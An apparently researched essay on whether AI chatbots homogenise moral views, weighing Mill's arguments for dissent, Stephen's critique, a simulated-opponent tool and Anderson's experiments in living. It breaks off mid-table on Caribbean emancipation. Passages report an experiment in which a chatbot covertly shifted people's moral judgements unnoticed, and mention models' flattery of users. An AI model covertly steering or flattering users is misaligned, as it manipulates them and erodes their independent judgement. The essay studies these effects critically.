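# Is AI-driven moral convergence a harm or a form of moral progress?

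## How AI could make moral views more alike, and why that is disputed

Moral convergence means that a population's moral views become more alike, whatever the cause and whether or not the views are correct. Schools, churches, laws and argument have all produced it, and AI may now be producing it in a new way. Many people ask a handful of chatbots questions about their lives, and the companies behind the chatbots use some of what people write back to build the next versions. If the chatbots lean towards certain moral answers, their users may come to lean the same way, and so may later chatbots.

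People disagree about whether that would be bad. One view, which draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, is that it would be a harm, because a society that takes its moral opinions from a few shared sources loses the dissent and the variety of lives that could reveal its mistakes. The opposing view is that it could be moral progress (a change for the better in moral beliefs or practices), because the aim is agreement on correct moral views, and a tool that helps people reach it sooner benefits them.

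### The loop in four steps

The worry about AI in particular is about a feedback loop in which AI systems learn moral views from people, influence people, and then learn again from the people they influenced.

Moral opinions enter a large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, at two points in its training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, using a very large body of human writing that contains its writers' moral opinions. People then compare the model's answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts it to give more answers of the kind they preferred, which partly reflect their own moral opinions. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of research from several fields, argue that next-word prediction favours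 common ways of putting things over rare ones. They add that what counts as common is itself skewed, because the norms of English-speaking and well-off people in rich countries have shaped so much of the text.

The model then advises many people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. ChatGPT alone reached 44% of adults, and Google's Gemini, the next most common, reached 24%. Only 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, covered about 639,000 conversations with different users in March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. The study sorted these conversations into nine subjects, including ethics, but health,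 careers, relationships and money made up 76% of them. Explicitly moral questions are therefore a small share of all conversations. The count probably understates moral influence, though, because advice about a partner or an employer often carries a moral judgement, and because the study left out general questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

Next, what people read influences how they write and rate. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that the experimenters had instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot moved ratings in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the effect grew over a two-week follow-up, though participants' views on punishment did not change. The control chatbot had no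 effect, and participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. The sample is small, and ordinary assistants are not instructed to persuade, so the experiment shows that a short conversation can move moral judgements, but not how often everyday advice does. Sourati and colleagues describe a related experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote social media posts with the help of a model that favoured one side. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey shifted towards that side.

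Finally, these people influence the next model. Anthropic's study contains a modest example. To reduce flattery, its researchers identified how people push back when Claude gives relationship advice, built artificial training scenarios from those patterns, and used them in training two later models. A copy of Claude graded the new answers against principles Anthropic had written, so no user's moral opinion went directly into the new models. But what some users typed still helped shape the advice that later users received.

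Developers cannot break this cycle just by keeping machine-written text out of their training data. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish it from "model collapse", the loss of quality that follows when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Filtering out that output cannot restore a population whose opinions formed without AI, and a sentence that a person typed unaided may still express a view she took from a chatbot.

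There is some evidence for each step in this process, but much less for the full cycle. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define AI delegation as adopting an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or deliberation. They concede that existing studies do not show it to be widespread, because most measure willingness or self-reported use and few observe what people do. Anthropic could not tell from its transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Sourati and colleagues list the lack of long-term studies among the open questions. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled the cycle mathematically and searched real chat logs for signs of it. They are concerned about lock-in, in which a dominant view is so entrenched that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

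AI could also make moral views more diverse. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can show people alternatives they would never otherwise have encountered, and that personalised systems, culturally varied models or distrust of machines may weaken the tendency to converge on one answer.

### One change of opinion, three histories

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the different kinds of convergence. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people think it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat, and some years later 900 of the 1,000 think so. The discussion below doesn't depend on whether they are right.

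This is convergence in a measurable sense. The chance that two people picked at random would disagree about the question fell from roughly 42% to 18%. If the share had risen from 30% to 70% instead, 400 people would have changed their minds, but there would have been no convergence because the chance of disagreement would still be 42%. A fall from 30% to 10% would have produced exactly as much convergence as the rise to 90%.

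In history A, the people who change their minds weigh arguments, visit farms to see how the animals live, ask what more expensive meat would mean for poor households, and hear from both farmers and campaigners. Fewer of them would have changed their minds if the farms had looked different or the arguments had been worse. This is convergence through reasons, which happens because people grasp considerations that bear on whether the view is correct.

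In history B, all 1,000 consult one assistant with a house view, a default answer left by its training, that buying such meat is wrong. The developer retrains the assistant on their replies, which support the house view more strongly as more people agree with it. If the first group of raters had leaned the other way, the same process would have carried the population towards the opposite opinion, perhaps from 30% down to 10%, with no change in the animals, the farms or the arguments. Homogenization is convergence produced by a cause that would have worked just as well for an opposite or worse view. (Sourati and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any narrowing of expression or thought.) The experiment with 53 people had this structure on a small scale, since the same kind of conversation moved people towards strictness or leniency depending on the experimenters' instructions to the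 chatbot.

In history C, people defer to an assistant that happens to be right. The story assumes that it is right, and a reader who thinks the opposite view correct can reverse the percentages. The defining feature of history C is moral deference, which means that people adopt a view because a source holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. If a neighbour asked them why buying the meat is wrong, they could only say that the assistant told them so. If they would have accepted the opposite answer just as readily, then history C is also homogenization, even though it ends in a correct view. The two positions disagree most clearly about this case. Somebody who cares only that people hold correct views will find little to regret, while somebody who follows Mill will think that the population has lost something even though it has the right answer.

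A pollster who visited at the beginning and at the end would record 30% and 90% in all three histories.

### Verdicts, reasons and ways of life

The poll also measures only people's verdicts. People who agree that buying the meat is wrong may have different reasons, such as the animals' pain, polluted rivers or a religious duty towards living creatures. People who share both verdict and reason may still act differently. One household gives up meat, another buys it from a neighbour with a dozen hens, and another goes on eating as before and campaigns to change the law. Verdicts, reasons and behaviour can each become more uniform while the other two stay varied.

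People and models can agree on a moral verdict but give different reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to several language models and to human annotators, three per case. For some cases, respondents also chose their reasons from a fixed list of principles. The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. For everyday wrongs, the researchers scored the overlap between two respondents' chosen principles from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.42 for pairs of human annotators, 0.69 for pairs of the strongest models, and 0.35 for pairs of one human and one model.

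In one case, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. In cases about duties and excuses, the models also chose promise-keeping much less often than the annotators, who chose it more than any other principle. There were only five annotators, all of broadly Central European background, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. But if users adopted the models' reasons along with their verdicts, people's moral reasoning could shift towards harm and respect and away from promises, and a survey of verdicts would not show the change.

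The same study helps show whether competing assistants amount to one source. The strongest models agreed with one another on the verdict 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the human annotators. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from a small sample, that models from different companies give systematically different weight to basic moral concerns such as loyalty, and that larger and more capable models differ more from a human baseline. Competition between companies may therefore preserve some variety in reasons even where the verdicts are nearly the same.

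Evidence about ways of life is thinner, and most of it concerns how people write about their lives. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food with AI help. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost details of ritual and region. The concern is a loss of what Mill called experiments in living, in which people try out ways of life and the results show others whether they are worth following. A population could keep its arguments and still have too few of these experiments. Individuals may not notice, because each of them can be better off. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites a similar finding about fiction, in which writers who took ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated as more creative individually but that were more similar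 to one another.

### Agreement and correctness are separate questions

Whether a population's moral views converge is a separate question from whether its prevailing view is correct. The meat example illustrates all four combinations of convergent or diverse and correct or mistaken, depending on which answer about meat we assume is true.

| | If buying the meat is wrong | If buying the meat is not wrong |
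|---|---|---|
| **At the start (30% think it wrong)** | Diverse, and most people are mistaken | Diverse, and most people are correct |
| **At the end (90% think it wrong)** | Convergent, and most people are correct | Convergent, and most people are mistaken |

So the rise to 90% is an improvement in one column and a decline in the other, and neither the amount of agreement nor its growth shows which column is accurate. Diversity of views doesn't show this either, because if a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, some people in a divided population must be wrong.

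Ways of life are less simple, because two people can live differently without either being mistaken. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that there are many genuine goods, that these often conflict, as freedom and equality can, and that no calculation reconciles them all. Lehrer concludes that the greatest danger is a single morality for every AI system. He mainly argues against regulators who would make one ethical code compulsory, and he accepts that the leading models still differ. His argument for variety is stronger on questions with several good answers than on those where one answer is a mistake.

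Agreement can also have value apart from correctness. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think*, the published version of the review by Sourati and colleagues acknowledges that some standardization makes communication easier and reduces coordination problems. Shared moral expectations plausibly help in the same way, whatever their content.

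### Moral realism and its denial

The four combinations do not depend on moral realism, the position that some moral claims are correct independently of what anyone thinks of them. Some who deny realism hold that moral claims express attitudes and do not describe facts, some that they are correct only relative to the standards of a person or a society, and some that they are all false. If realism is true, a whole population can agree and be wrong, as whole populations once were in believing that the sun circles the earth, and the feedback loop matters because it could carry everyone towards the truth or away from it. If realism is false, there is no independent fact to miss, but people can still end up with views that they would reject if they were better informed, or that do great damage to others. Qiu and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They worry about convergence on false beliefs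 where there is objective truth, and on harmful beliefs where there is none, giving slavery and racism as examples of the latter. Someone who denies realism can therefore read "correct" as "what people would still accept after informed reflection". The four combinations fail only under a relativism on which a view is correct whenever most of a society holds it. On that theory, the 90% in history B would be right because the assistant had persuaded them, and they would have been equally right had it persuaded them of the opposite.

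## Mill's argument that true opinions need dissent

The best-known defence of moral disagreement is the chapter on thought and discussion in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was arguing against coercion, and held that if all of mankind but one shared an opinion, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them. But his reasons concern what happens to beliefs when nobody disputes them, so they are also relevant when a population's moral views converge without coercion. Two of his four reasons apply even when the prevailing opinion is entirely true.

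### Four arguments for hearing dissenters

Mill begins with human fallibility.

1. Any opinion that people want to silence may be true, because they can be mistaken.
2. If they silence it, they make it harder for everyone to find out that it is true.
3. Therefore, silencing an opinion always risks losing a truth.

Mill's evidence is mostly historical. In his view, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius had as much reason as any ruler to think himself the best and most enlightened man of his time, yet he persecuted Christianity out of a sense of duty. Mill also rejected the idea that truth always survives persecution. The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time.

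If the prevailing view is correct and complete, silencing those who reject it suppresses no truth, and this argument loses most of its force. The part that remains is Mill's distinction between presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, and presuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. Only the first justifies confidence in the opinion. If nobody may question a correct view, the people who hold it have no good way of knowing that it is correct.

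The argument from partial truth covers what Mill thought was the commonest case.

1. On moral and political questions, the prevailing opinion is often true but seldom the whole truth.
2. Dissenting opinions often contain some of what it leaves out, mixed with error.
3. Very few people are impartial enough to put the parts together alone, so it takes a contest between people who each defend one part.
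4. Therefore, a society without dissenters is likely to miss part of the truth.

Mill's example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked modern civilisation when nearly all educated people in the eighteenth century admired it. Mill thought the admirers were closer to the truth, but that Rousseau saw the worth of a simple life and the damage done by artificial manners, which they had overlooked. The argument works when a view is correct but incomplete, and fails when it is both correct and complete. Buying factory-farmed meat could be wrong, for example, and people who defend buying it because more expensive meat would burden poor households could still know something that the majority has neglected. Mill added that on questions like property versus equality, the side in the minority at the time deserves encouragement because it represents the interests that people are neglecting.

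Mill then drops the supposition that the prevailing opinion might be false, and asks how people will hold it if nobody contests it.

1. On moral questions the truth depends on a balance of conflicting reasons, so understanding why an opinion is true includes understanding why the alternatives fail.
2. Most people learn this only when somebody contests the opinion in earnest.
3. Therefore, if nobody contests a true opinion, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it.

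Mill's argument that people lose sight of the grounds for an undisputed opinion applies fully even when the opinion is correct. Its most contestable premise is that there is always something to be said on both sides of a moral question. Mill exempted geometry, where a student can understand a theorem without meeting anyone who denies it. Someone who thinks a few moral questions are equally one-sided, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for amusement, can reply that nobody needs an opponent to understand the answers to those questions.

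Mill also rejected the idea that ordinary people can leave the arguments to specialists. The specialists would still need to hear the objections, he argued, and could not know that their answers were satisfactory unless the objectors could say they weren't. The Catholic Church of his day let trusted clergy read heretical books and mostly kept those books from everyone else. Mill granted that this made the clergy better advocates, but he thought it left the rest of the faithful without the same mental training. Even people who care only about correct verdicts should worry, because Mill observed that beliefs without grounds "give way before the slightest semblance of an argument". People who adopted the right view about meat because an AI assistant gave it to them could lose that view just as easily.

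The last argument is about conduct.

1. People who have to defend a belief keep in mind what it means and what it requires of them.
2. Once a belief is dominant, most people inherit it and seldom have to defend it.
3. Therefore, they go on repeating the words, but the belief gradually stops guiding what they do.

Mill's example is the Christianity of his own time. He thought that scarcely one Christian in a thousand tested his conduct by the New Testament's precepts, although all sincerely said they believed them, and that the early Christians had been quite different. This argument from lost meaning also holds when the prevailing view is correct, but the evidence for it is weaker. People had to be unusually committed to join a persecuted sect, so they would have differed from people born into an established church even if argument did nothing to keep beliefs alive. Mill conceded that small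 sects keep their vitality for other reasons too, and that people learn the full meaning of some truths only through experience, usually painful. His case supports the claim that opposition helps a belief guide conduct, but it does not show that opposition is the only thing that can.

### Mill's own answer about agreement

Mill considered whether the need for dissent means that some people must remain in error so that others can understand the truth, and he denied that it does. He wrote that as mankind improves, the number of undisputed doctrines will constantly increase, and that human well-being can almost be measured by the number and importance of these uncontested truths. He considered this narrowing of opinion both inevitable and indispensable, "salutary in the case of true opinions" but "dangerous and noxious when the opinions are erroneous".

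Mill thought the loss of opponents was "no trifling drawback", though the benefit of everyone's recognising the truth outweighed it. Where a truth has no opponents left, he wanted teachers to provide "some contrivance" that would make the difficulties as vivid to a learner as if a dissenter were pressing them on him. He gave two past examples. Socrates questioned people who had merely picked up common opinions until they saw that they did not understand them, and medieval universities held formal disputations in which students had to defend their own view and refute the opposing one. Mill thought the education of his own day had nothing to replace either.

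Mill is therefore closer than his reputation suggests to those who think the aim is agreement on correct moral views. He thought convergence on a true opinion was good on balance, and he did not want anyone to preserve an error for the sake of variety.

In the next chapter of *On Liberty*, however, he added a condition about how people reach agreement. He wrote that unity of opinion is undesirable "unless resulting from the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions", at least until people are far better at recognising all sides of the truth. The two statements fit together because nobody can look up the correct answer to a disputed moral question. People can best judge whether their agreement is salutary or noxious by asking whether the prevailing view has survived open comparison with its rivals.

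This condition favours one of the three histories in the meat example, the one in which people weigh arguments and visit farms. It counts against the one in which a house view reinforces itself. The history in which people defer to an assistant that happens to be right is harder to judge. Mill's remark that universal recognition outweighs the loss of opponents seems to favour it, but he was describing controversies that had ended, and in this history no controversy took place. Earlier in the same chapter he called a true opinion without grounds "but one superstition the more". He also wrote that truth gains more from the errors of someone who thinks for himself, after proper study, than from the true opinions of people who do not let themselves think. He would probably have considered the change a poor sort of progress, though it doesn't follow that he would have preferred most people to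 keep the mistaken view.

### Whether the argument applies when nobody bans anything

AI assistants do not forbid anyone to speak or read, so a critic could say that Mill's chapter, as an argument against silencing people, does not apply to them.

The critic is largely right about the argument from fallibility. For Mill, assuming infallibility means deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling sure of a doctrine. A company whose assistant has a default answer about meat does not do this if the assistant also sets out the opposing case when someone asks. Training the assistant to withhold that case would come closer, although users could still find it elsewhere.

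The arguments from lost grounds and lost meaning differ in that they require dissent itself, not only permission to dissent. In his summary, Mill wrote that people will hold a true opinion as a prejudice unless others are allowed to contest it and "actually" do. If everyone is free to object but nobody does, people will hold the opinion as a prejudice just as they would under a ban.

Mill also believed that pressures other than law could suppress dissent much as a ban does. He thought social stigma had replaced English law as the main threat to free opinion, because the threat of exclusion from work deters people who need to earn a living as much as prison would. Such intolerance "kills no one, roots out no opinions", but it leads people to disguise what they think. In the chapter on individuality he described gentler influences. He complained that people of different classes and districts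 now read the same things and "have their hopes and fears directed to the same objects". He blamed better education, easier travel, expanding commerce and the growing power of public opinion, none of which forbids anything. The resulting custom allowed change, "provided all change together". A population whose views all shift when a popular AI assistant is retrained would fit that description.

Mill also anticipated the distinction between homogenization and convergence through reasons. He wrote that most people rely on the judgement of "the world", by which each means the part of it he meets, such as his party, his church and his class. It does not trouble them that they rely on one world rather than another by accident, or that the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. An AI assistant that someone consults every day could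 become part of that person's "world".

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a paper on how the range of topics in AI output narrows, describes how this could happen without any pressure. It does not treat uniform output as bad in itself, since training that makes answers more accurate and less toxic also makes them more alike. It argues that the problem begins when AI summaries and chatbots become so much easier to use than the alternatives that people seldom meet a view outside the narrow set these systems promote. Personalised systems could confine each user to an even smaller set. The paper gives no measurements for this part of its argument, and it leaves open how often people who use chatbots also read and talk elsewhere.

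Stigma works through fear, and a chatbot user has little to fear. She can ask for the best case against her own opinion and get it within seconds, without risking anyone's disapproval. In that respect she is freer than the Victorians Mill described. She is more like his example of the person who learns everything from teachers or books and "is under no compulsion to hear both sides". Mill could ask the public to stop punishing heretics, but that would not help people who never think to ask for the other side.

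Mill wrote that societies had done best when ordinary people let wiser ones guide them, provided that the wise only pointed out the way and did not compel anyone to follow. A defender of AI advice could quote this in its favour, but would need to add Mill's condition that people follow with their eyes open, which the 53 people in the chatbot persuasion experiment did not do.

### James Fitzjames Stephen's objections

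James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer who later became a judge, wrote the most prominent Victorian attack on Mill's position, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty*, the foreword to a modern edition, explains the two beliefs that set him most clearly against Mill.

Stephen argued that liberty is valuable only as a means to the well-being of society. He said that asking how much liberty people should have is like asking how large the hole in a water pipe should be, which depends on the water, the pipe and what the water is for. He therefore rejected any simple rule about liberty and wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion in each case. Applied to opinions, this suggests that some dissent may do more harm than good.

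Much of Mill's case survives this objection, because he defends discussion for its benefits, such as correcting errors and understanding truths. He also answered the proposal to weigh the usefulness of each opinion, arguing that usefulness is itself open to dispute and that people cannot judge it fairly without hearing those who hold the opinion. Anyone who follows Stephen's method therefore needs to hear dissenters before deciding, though Mill's argument does not show that they must indefinitely give the same attention to an objection they have already examined many times. Mill thought they should at least leave the question open, since even confidence in Newton's physics depended on everyone being free to challenge it.

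Stephen also believed that morality consists partly of the fear of other people's disapproval. He thought that this fear restrains far more people from far more acts than the criminal law does, and that without such discipline most people would drift into idle and empty lives. If he was right, the social pressure that Mill deplored helps make a shared morality work, and a society that removed it would weaken that morality as well as its prejudices.

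Mill and Stephen were closer on this point than they seem. Mill accepted that people may use disapproval, and where necessary force, against acts that harm others, but he objected to pressure against opinions and against conduct that mainly concerns the person himself. Stephen wanted public opinion to respect privacy scrupulously, and said that regulating love and friendship by law or public opinion was like pulling an eyelash out of someone's eye with tongs. The remaining dispute is whether a society can keep disapproving firmly of bad acts while tolerating people who defend them. Mill thought it could, if people judged their opponents by how honestly and fairly they argued, whichever side they took.

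Mill's contemporary, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, granted in his largely unflattering *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) that Stephen had found the right arguments to use against *On Liberty*. But he complained that Stephen attacked Mill and the followers of the French philosopher Auguste Comte in turn without seeming to notice that they held opposite views about society's authority over the individual, which made Stephen's position inconsistent.

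Stephen criticised Mill, but his views give only limited support to AI-driven convergence. He valued a shared morality because people enforce it on one another. An assistant that gives everyone the same advice about eating meat may produce agreement, but it does not shun those who ignore the advice, so any restraint would still have to come from neighbours. Stephen also wanted reform to start from a society's own time, place and circumstances, which fits badly with giving users in every country the same answers.

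### Whether AI could replace the lost opponent

AI might provide the contrivance Mill wished for, and so help to solve the problem it may be causing. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe CONSIDER, a prototype based explicitly on Mill. It is for what they call radical moral disagreements, such as those over abortion, immigration or war, in which positions are tied to people's identities and there may be no principled middle ground.

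A user chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a particular war was justified. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary that she confirms or corrects. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees, including their core values, the commitments they would not give up, their specific claims, and their main reason for rejecting her view. A third agent plays this opponent in an argument with her and tries to establish whether they disagree about facts or about which values should come first. Other models then analyse the transcript and show her where she and the opponent agreed and differed, how far she acknowledged uncertainty, and which moral concerns, such as harm or fairness, featured most.

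The researchers fix the opposing profile before the debate begins because language models tend to agree with users and copy their wording. An opponent invented during the conversation would tend to become a mirror image of whatever the user said. All the agents run on Meta's language model Llama-3, and the researchers shaped their behaviour entirely through written instructions.

CONSIDER aims to help users understand their own values and opposing ones better, not to move them towards the middle. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that somebody who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinion about immigration after a short chat may have reconsidered, or may have been tired or deferential, and nobody can tell which from the score. Sixteen experts tried their tool in February 2026 and helped to identify seven kinds of risk, but nobody has yet measured its effects on users, so we do not know whether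 it gives people the benefits that Mill described.

Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them. He thought it was not enough to learn these arguments from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with their refutations attached. People get something close to this when they ask an ordinary AI assistant with a built-in view to summarise the other side. Mill recommended imagining opponents only if a truth has no real ones, and then giving them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could devise.

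By that standard, CONSIDER deals with the wrong questions. Mill wanted his contrivance for truths that nobody disputes any more, whereas the abortion debate has millions of sincere people on each side. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues can reasonably reply that many people now avoid such conversations because of the social and emotional consequences. Real opponents are little help to people who won't talk to them, and the researchers present CONSIDER as preparation for those conversations. Their design may be better suited to the task Mill had in mind. A student who has never met anyone who defends slavery could argue against a simulated defender and find out whether she can explain why slavery is wrong.

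Sincere believers also do things that a simulated opponent cannot do, or does less well. They can object that a reply has missed their point, which was Mill's reason for thinking that even specialists need real critics. A language model can produce the same objection, but nobody who holds the view has confirmed that the reply missed the point. Believers may also bring considerations from their own lives that nobody has written down. A cattle farmer, for example, may know something about the effects of a meat boycott that is absent from a model's training data.

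The range of simulated opponents may be narrow too. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list this among their risks, and warn of an appearance of pluralism without genuine diversity. Machidon and colleagues found that the strongest models gave similar moral reasons, which gives some grounds for concern. However, those models were giving their own verdicts, and instructing them to argue for a particular opposing view might draw out a wider range. If the range is narrow, many users who each believed they had faced a different opponent would have faced much the same one.

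Another difficulty is how hard the opponent should try. Mill imagined a dissenter "eager for his conversion". CONSIDER's opponent is more restrained, because the researchers want to challenge users without provoking the hostility that makes them avoid these subjects. They worry that an opponent who never concedes will encourage people to argue to win, and that one who concedes too readily will not challenge them. An AI system built to convert people would match Mill's description more closely, but it would also resemble the chatbot in the persuasion experiment. CONSIDER's users at least know that their opponent is there to disagree.

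Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also cite psychological research in which arguments against a belief tied to someone's identity sometimes strengthened it. This is a problem for any simple version of Mill's theory, but Mill noticed it himself. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and said that its benefits go to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". A private debate with a chatbot has no bystander, because the only person present is defending her own view. The analysis at the end of CONSIDER may partly substitute for one, since it lets her read the exchange afterwards with less at stake.

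Simulated dissent therefore seems most promising for the argument from lost grounds, because a person can learn why alternatives to her view fail by arguing against strong versions of them. It helps less with the arguments from fallibility and partial truth, because a model can usefully revive a forgotten objection but may not find one that people have never considered. Nobody has tested whether it helps with the argument from lost meaning, which would require checking whether users act differently afterwards.

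How people use such a tool will matter as much as how well it argues. Practising on it may help them listen better when they talk to someone who disagrees with them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also recognise a danger they call displacement, in which users come to prefer an artificial opponent to people because it is patient and arguing with it carries no social risk. Sincere dissenters would then be as free to speak as before, but fewer people would hear them.

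## Mill's experiments in living as moral evidence

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill extended his defence of free opinion to conduct, because even hearing every argument about a way of life does not show a person what it is like to live it. He reasoned that imperfect people need "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions, so that anyone who wishes can test the worth of a way of life in practice. He limited this freedom to conduct that people undertake at their own risk. For example, someone may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but may not deliver it to an angry crowd outside a dealer's house.

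### Why discussion is not enough

Mill thought customs were evidence of what earlier generations had learned, and that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had discovered anything yet. But the people who formed a custom may have had too narrow an experience, or drawn the wrong lesson from it. And a lesson that is right for most people may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. Discussion alone cannot fix these problems, because it relies on experience people already have. In Mill's day people could argue about whether a couple who divided paid work and childcare equally would be content, but so few had tried it that the arguments were mostly guesses.

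Mill also complained that a person who follows custom merely because it is custom gets no practice in choosing. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. A reader who rejects this claim about the value of choosing can still accept that untried ways of life leave gaps in the evidence.

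Mill said much less about what counts as a result. One test is whether a life suits the person living it. A man cannot get boots that fit, he wrote, unless someone makes them to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and a life is harder to fit than a boot. Another test is what other people notice, since meeting someone unlike ourselves is usually what first draws our attention to our own shortcomings, or to the possibility of combining their strengths with ours. He thought it would become clear over time which unusual practices are "fit to be converted into customs". He offered no measurements, and his main historical evidence was a contrast, owing a good deal to Victorian prejudice, between a varied, improving Europe and a uniform, stationary China.

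The first two tests are in tension. If people differ as much as the shapes of their feet do, they can learn little from a neighbour's success about how they themselves should live. Mill needed people to be similar enough to learn from one another but different enough to be worth watching, and he didn't explain how to tell which results apply to other people.

### Mill's breakdown as a test of his father's theory

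The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, used Mill's own life to give a fuller account of what counts as a result of an experiment in living. His father, James Mill, followed Jeremy Bentham, who held that the good is pleasure. As *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains, Bentham thought that pleasures do not differ in quality and that the connection between a pleasure and its object is arbitrary. If so, an educator can teach a child to take pleasure in almost anything. James Mill used praise and blame to teach his son to take pleasure in the general good. On Bentham's theory, the son should have grown up to be happy working for reform.

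Mill recalled in his *Autobiography* that at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and realised he would not. A long depression followed. He concluded that his habit of analysing everything had worn away the pleasure his education had taught him to take in the general good, and he found nothing in Bentham's theory that could restore it. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and he came to believe that cultivating one's feelings is essential to a good life.

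Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes the standard Anderson drew from this episode. The crucial test of a conception of the good is whether it gives a person a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling and that can explain and resolve her predicament. The experiment therefore does not measure pleasure. James Mill's theory failed because his son could not use it to explain his crisis or recover from it, whereas he could do both with the view he adopted afterwards.

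A critic could object that experience can show people how to reach a goal but not which goals are good. Anderson's standard partly avoids this objection, because the test is whether someone can go on holding a conception of the good after living by it, not whether a measurement proves it good. But Mill was a single subject with no comparison case. Overwork, a severe childhood or an ordinary depression might explain his crisis, and he interpreted the result himself. One such case can refute the claim that this kind of education reliably makes people happy, but it gives much weaker support to the theory he adopted afterwards. The experiment also broke the condition Mill later set, since his father ran it on a child who had not agreed to the risk.

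Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, got a different result from similar principles. Between 1813 and 1816 he presented the village as an experiment. He housed his workers well, postponed child labour so that children could go to school, and by all accounts made a great deal of money. He announced that his principles applied to all times, persons and circumstances. But Schliesser points out that Owen published neither his methods nor his data, and that he taught the villagers his principles from a very early age. Their approval would therefore have been poor evidence for those principles.

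### The end of slavery as an experiment

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) later applied the idea to whole societies. She asks how people can tell that a change in their norms is progress without assuming the answer they prefer, and proposes looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms by learning something, that is a reason to think the change was for the better. Experiments in living are one way of learning, and methods for reducing bias are another. Her main example is the abolition of slavery.

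Argument alone had done a poor job of correcting people's views on slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* reports that one of Anderson's lectures opens with John Newton, a deeply religious slave-ship captain who had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists seriously challenged it. Careful reasoning could also mislead people who opposed slavery. In a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she discusses the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights immediately but slaves to be freed gradually, because he feared that freeing them at once would ruin the economy and their owners. His plan would have kept many of them in slavery for decades. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

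She calls this reasoning, in which people imagine an arrangement and consult their reactions to it, "simulated deliberation". She argues that even people who think hard about a real decision are often surprised by how it turns out, so they should trust an imagined decision even less. What slaves did was better evidence. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping northwards, and no stream of free workers headed south asking to be enslaved.

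Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of its colonies from August 1834. Readex's *Envisaging Freedom on the Eve of Emancipation* explains that the law gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and forced most former slaves into a restrictive "apprenticeship". Antigua, Barbuda, Bermuda and the Caymans had no apprenticeship, and elsewhere it ended in 1838. The historian Pieter Emmer's *The Big Disappointment* gives an unfavourable account of how the predictions made by both sides of the emancipation debate turned out in the Caribbean.

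| Prediction | Who made it | What happened, on Emmer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Freed people will not work unless someone forces them | Many opponents of emancipation | They worked, but many did so on their own land or only seasonally on the plantations |
| Plantation output will fall sharply | Opponents of emancipation | It fell in most of the region, though plantations prospered on some crowded smaller islands |
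| Freed people will become a hard-working, pious and better-off peasantry | Many abolitionists | They gained personal freedom, but most became poorer |

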